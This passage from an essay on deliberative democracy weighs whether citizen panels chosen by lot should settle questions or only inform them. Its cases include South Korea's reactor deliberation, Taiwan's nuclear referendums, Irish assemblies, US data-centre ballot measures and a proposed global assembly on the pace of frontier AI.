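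Fishkin adds that a deliberative poll with a good sample shows what an informed public would think. He mostly treats the result as a recommendation that voters and officials have good reason to take seriously. Landemore goes further and would let citizens chosen by lot make laws. She argues that elections favour people who are ambitious, confident or well connected, while a lottery also reaches people who would never stand for office. In *Democratic Reason* (2013) she argued that a varied group often finds better answers than a more uniform group of abler people, because its members notice different things.

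Unlike legislators, participants also have no campaign to fund or party leadership to obey. However, the Korean disputes over the sourcebook and the speakers show that interest groups will try to influence the organisers instead.

### What people outside are asked to do

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont, of Northwestern University, rejects the case for binding people who did not take part. She argues that if a random sample decides, everyone else has to defer blindly. They must obey whether or not the reasons convince them, and they have no control over the people who decided.

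Supporters say that participants are like the public and also that they know more than the public. Lafont sees a tension between these claims, because the more participants learn, the less they think like the people outside. Their verdict changes little if it matches existing opinion, but if it differs, most people have to accept a view they reject, because others of the same age, sex and region came to hold it.

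The Korean figures support her on this point. Most participants who opposed the reactors at the start still opposed them at the end, and people who had started with other opinions outvoted them. A voter who also opposed the reactors from the start but did not take part may still accept the verdict out of respect for majority rule, despite having had no vote in the decision.

Defenders of choosing panels by lot can answer that people already defer to decisions they took no part in. Few voters read the laws that parliaments pass, and elections cannot remove most judges. Critics usually respond that voters choose between parties with known aims and can vote them out later, while judges must publish their reasons. A panel chosen by lot has no programme beforehand and dissolves before anyone can hold it to account.

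If participants published their reasons, people who did not take part could judge the argument for themselves and would defer less blindly. But a deliberative poll produces percentages instead of an argument, and a citizens' jury writes down its reasons but is too small to represent a population. An organiser with enough money could ask a large sample to vote and smaller groups drawn from it to explain each side's vote.

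Some people could never have been chosen to take part. Huang and colleagues report that anti-nuclear groups wanted places for young people and future generations, for people living near the plants, and for residents of Milyang, where villagers had fought a high-voltage power line, but the organisers did not agree. The people who will inherit the waste cannot vote in a referendum or an election either, so their absence from the deliberation is no reason to prefer those methods.

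### Who answers for the decision

One way to meet Lafont's objection is to leave the final decision with elected politicians, as South Korea did when the cabinet adopted the verdict. Voters then know who is responsible, unless the politicians blame the decision on the participants, as critics accused Moon of doing.

The best reply is that politicians already avoid blame in less open ways, such as by appointing a commission of experts or putting off a decision until after an election. Moon publicly said he was handing over the choice, so anyone who disapproved knew whom to hold responsible. The 2017 vote also left nuclear policy open to later voters, since Yoon was still free to campaign against the phase-out and scrap it.

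A government could also state its own preference before the deliberation and defend the final decision as its own. If it states a preference first, participants may suspect that the answer is already fixed or feel pressure to agree. The only drawback of defending the decision afterwards is political discomfort.

### Whether the public does accept it

Surveys can show whether people accept such decisions, but not whether they should. *Public support for deliberative citizens' assemblies selected through sortition* (2023), by Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues, reports a survey in 15 Western European countries about assemblies whose members are chosen by lot. Support was highest among people with less education, little confidence in their own political competence and a dislike of political elites. It also depended partly on whether respondents expected an assembly to produce the policy they wanted.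 In a German experiment by Saskia Goldberg and André Bächtiger, respondents comparing imaginary citizen forums likewise thought better of those that recommended what they already favoured.

This is a serious weakness, because a legitimate decision is supposed to give the losers a reason to accept it. But people also judge courts and elections partly by whether they win.

In *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (2023), Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere tested on 3,102 Belgians how the government's response to a mini-public affects political support. Support was higher than after an ordinary decision by politicians when the government adopted the mini-public's recommendations in full, and lower when it did not. A sponsor that expects to reject a mini-public's advice may therefore do better not to convene one.

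The size of a citizen panel may matter more to the people outside it than to the conclusion it reaches. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argued in a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs that random samples of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 people tend to reach the same conclusions. But Tang added that even a sample of 10,000 would leave out most of the world's people, who need other places to take part. A larger sample does little to meet Lafont's objection, because it still leaves out almost everyone.

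The Korean deliberation shows how losing sides behave in practice, since each camp lost one of the two main questions. Opponents of the reactors said they respected the participants' decision but complained that the contest had been uneven. The winners promised to listen to them. Greenpeace and 559 citizens still went on with a lawsuit they had started in 2016 against the construction permit. In February 2019 a Seoul court found the permit partly unlawful but refused to cancel it, because cancellation would do too much harm to the public interest.

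The nuclear camp lost the vote on long-term policy and was less willing to accept the result. In November 2018, professors and opposition legislators who wanted to abolish the phase-out demanded a referendum. They had better grounds for reopening their question, because the government had never promised to follow the vote on long-term policy.

### When everybody votes

The professors had taken the idea of a referendum from Taiwan, where voters had just rejected a nuclear phase-out. A referendum asks every adult, so nobody has to defer to a panel of strangers. It also reduces the bias that comes from relying on volunteers, though people can still choose not to vote.

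Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party won power in 2016 promising a "nuclear-free homeland", and in January 2017 a law set 2025 as the deadline. A pro-nuclear group, Nuclear Mythbusters, proposed a referendum to repeal it. According to Huang and colleagues, the election commission made the group remove the words "restart the nuclear power plant" from its proposal, then turned away 24,000 extra signatures. The commission later declared the petition 2,326 signatures short, and a court ordered it to accept the extra signatures.

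In Taiwan's referendum of November 2018, 59.49 per cent voted to repeal the clause that set a 2025 deadline for ending nuclear power, nearly the same share that had backed the reactors in South Korea. The clause lapsed three days later. But the government said it would still phase out nuclear power by 2025, arguing that voters had abolished only the timetable. The economics ministry then confirmed that it would not extend the life of any plant.

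A legally effective vote by about 10 million people therefore changed less than a vote by 471 people that had no legal force. The government's reading of the question was convenient for it but accurate, since the question only removed a date. The commission had a legal reason to cut the words about restarting plants, because each referendum may cover only one matter. But without those words, voters could not tell the government what to do next, as participants could with the Korean question about the reactors.

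Taiwan's legislature changed the rules in June 2019 so that referendums would no longer fall on the same day as general elections. Civic groups warned that turnout would drop. In December 2021, about 53 per cent of voters opposed starting up the unfinished fourth nuclear plant.

The last reactor, at the Maanshan plant, shut down in May 2025. That August, voters decided whether the plant should go on operating if the authorities confirmed that it was safe. The result was 74 per cent in favour, but turnout was under 30 per cent and the proposal failed:

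| | November 2018 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Repeal the 2025 phase-out date | Keep Maanshan running if it is safe |
| Share in favour | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| Votes in favour | 5.9 million | 4.3 million |
| Same day as elections | Yes | No |
| Outcome | Passed | Failed, 659,000 votes short |

The law required the votes in favour to exceed a quarter of the electorate, or about 5 million. Opponents had little reason to vote, since their votes mattered only if the other side reached that number. In a poll on the same question earlier in August, 66.4 per cent agreed and 22.1 per cent disagreed. Among people with an opinion, that is three to one, the same balance as in the vote. So the people who stayed at home appear to have thought much like those who voted, but their absence decided the outcome. President Lai Ching-te nevertheless said afterwards that people wanted more varied sources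 of energy, and that he would consider safer nuclear technology that produced less waste.

American voters gave a clearer answer on AI infrastructure in November 2026. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states, most of them meant to restrict construction. The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Each decision concerned one place and one authority, so the losers had the usual reason to accept it: they had voted and their neighbours had outnumbered them.

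However, voters could not question the developers and the utility together, or trade a building permit for a lower electricity bill. Neighbouring towns had no vote on projects that may now move to them. A jury would have handled these details better, but it would have had trouble overruling a town that had voted.

Ireland has combined citizens' assemblies with referendums. In 2017 an assembly voted by 64 per cent to allow abortion without restriction as to reason, and in 2018 voters removed the constitutional ban by 66.4 per cent. The assembly was a good guide to public opinion, and the public still had the final say. In March 2024 voters rejected two amendments on family and care that grew out of another assembly, by 67.7 and 73.9 per cent. The government had weakened the assembly's wording on care, so voters may not have disagreed with the assembly itself, but the defeats still show why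 an assembly's vote should not simply replace the public's.

### A global assembly to set the pace of AI

No electorate or single government controls how fast the most capable AI models improve. Most Americans seem to want them to improve more slowly. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which 55 to 77 per cent said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction. Austin points out that a handful of executives and officials, whom nobody can hold to account, are making these decisions. The strongest point in favour of a global lottery is that the present alternative is mostly a few companies, not the elected government with which critics compare it.

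*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) made the case for a global assembly on AI. In early 2024 Landemore hoped that a permanent assembly would begin at a United Nations summit that September. The proposal became more concrete in 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. Eleven days later *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay written with Tang, explained why this agreement would not stop the race.

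Landemore and Tang describe a race among American companies within a larger race between the United States and China. Each company can use the international race as an excuse not to slow down, by saying that China would then win.

They compare both races to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but each can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Every hunter would rather have the stag, so a hunter leaves only for fear that someone else will. The stag stands for a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare for the lead that one company or country gains by racing on.

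Suppose that a shared slowdown is worth *S* to a company and racing on is worth *H*, that slowing down alone is worth nothing, and that each of *k* rivals will keep its promise with probability *q*. The company should slow down if

*q*^*k* × *S* > *H*

If a company gains twice as much when every company keeps its word as it can safely get alone, keeping its own word pays off only if it is confident enough that its rivals will do the same. With one rival, it must think the rival more than 50 per cent likely to do so. With four, it must be more than 84 per cent sure of each. Landemore and Tang therefore call for reassurance to raise that confidence, instead of a world regulator with power to compel.

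Reassuring rivals requires a way to verify what the companies do and a witness that every party believes. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators access to their systems similar to that of employees. But the companies hire these evaluators and set the risk thresholds, so a rival government has little reason to trust the evaluators. Landemore and Tang argue that an assembly as varied as humanity, and independent of the companies and governments, could slow the AI race in a way that slogans cannot.

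The assembly's power over companies and states would thus come from people believing it. A month earlier, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* had described the force such a body would have in a different project, a global constitution for AI. The constitution would bind in the way the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners would cite it, and violators would lose reputation. Those that refused to take part could also lose access to joint safety research and to favourable arrangements for chips and computing power.

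States would have to apply that last sanction, and the United States is both a main supplier of advanced chips and one of the two governments that the plan most needs to restrain. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". If leaders believe this, they value racing alone more than a shared slowdown. Each side would then do better to race even if it were certain that the other would slow down, so the problem is not a stag hunt. An assembly cannot fix that by reassuring people. It might change how leaders value the outcomes if their own voters took up its verdict, but that would be slower.

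Landemore's August plan would start with a consultation run through companies' chatbots, because only they can reach a billion people quickly. Chatbot users are not a random sample of humanity, but she replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the constitutions. This argument works much better for a founding document that people can amend for two centuries than for a limit on AI that matters over the next few years. She also acknowledges a finding by The Economist that many models' values are more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries of a world survey, so a summary written by AI could lean towards one culture.

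Her main safeguard is to work in stages. The quick consultation would produce a draft, and online discussions among people would test it. The results of national assemblies and referendums would then go to a final global assembly, which could change or replace the draft. The UN would convene that assembly so that the technology companies would not control the outcome.

The stages also help with the worry that an early verdict could close the subject, which is raised in *World Citizen Assembly about AI Announcement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post imagines a world assembly on climate in the early 1970s that treated air pollution as urgent and climate change as a distant problem. People might have cited it for decades. Later stages would allow correction if somebody paid for them. The companies' record is not encouraging. Landemore advised a 2023 programme at OpenAI that funded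 ten teams to test ways of collecting public views, and she says it never came close to what the company's reach could support. Anthropic used principles from about 1,000 Americans to train an experimental model that year, but wrote the constitution it published in January 2026 with a small internal team and a few outside experts.

Two difficulties remain that better design can reduce but not remove. About one person in six lives in China, and organisers could hardly recruit there without the government's permission, so independence from governments would be hard to achieve. There is also no elected world government to take responsibility for the verdict, as the Korean cabinet did, or to overrule a global assembly that made a mistake. The UN's Global Dialogue and its new scientific panel on AI, described in Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026), assess evidence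 and build agreement but do not make binding rules.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises the emphasis on lotteries and deliberation, and argues that researchers should study enduring publics and how they shape collective behaviour. A limit on AI would need people to keep demanding it after the panel has dissolved, and unions, churches or campaign groups are better placed to do that.

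### Settling a question or informing the people who settle it

This disagreement is much smaller if a mini-public informs a decision that somebody else makes. Lafont accepts that use. In her view, a mini-public can challenge a majority that has not thought a subject through, or draw attention to something politicians are ignoring. This gives people who did not take part new arguments to consider, without requiring anyone to follow the mini-public's conclusions.

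In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, a panel of about 20 voters studies a measure on the coming ballot, questions both campaigns and writes a one-page statement. The state prints the statement in the pamphlet it sends to every household, and the whole electorate then votes on the measure. A similar statement on a data centre could have set out the likely effect on electricity bills and water before the November 2026 votes.

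The right role also varies with the task. According to *What an AI Citizens Assembly Should and Should Not Decide*, a 2026 forum post, assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and to reviewing whether institutions acted properly. They are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical failure, which takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secret information. Officials have to act in an emergency, but an assembly can set limits in advance on what they may do.

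Under this division, a global assembly on frontier AI would have a narrower job than setting the pace of development. It could say how much risk of disaster people would accept for faster progress, and which signs of danger should trigger a halt. Engineers would turn its answers into tests, and governments would negotiate the limits. This is roughly the advisory role that Citizens' Track on AI seeks. Its supporters should also ask each government to promise a public reply, so that a minister who rejected the advice would have to explain why to voters at home.
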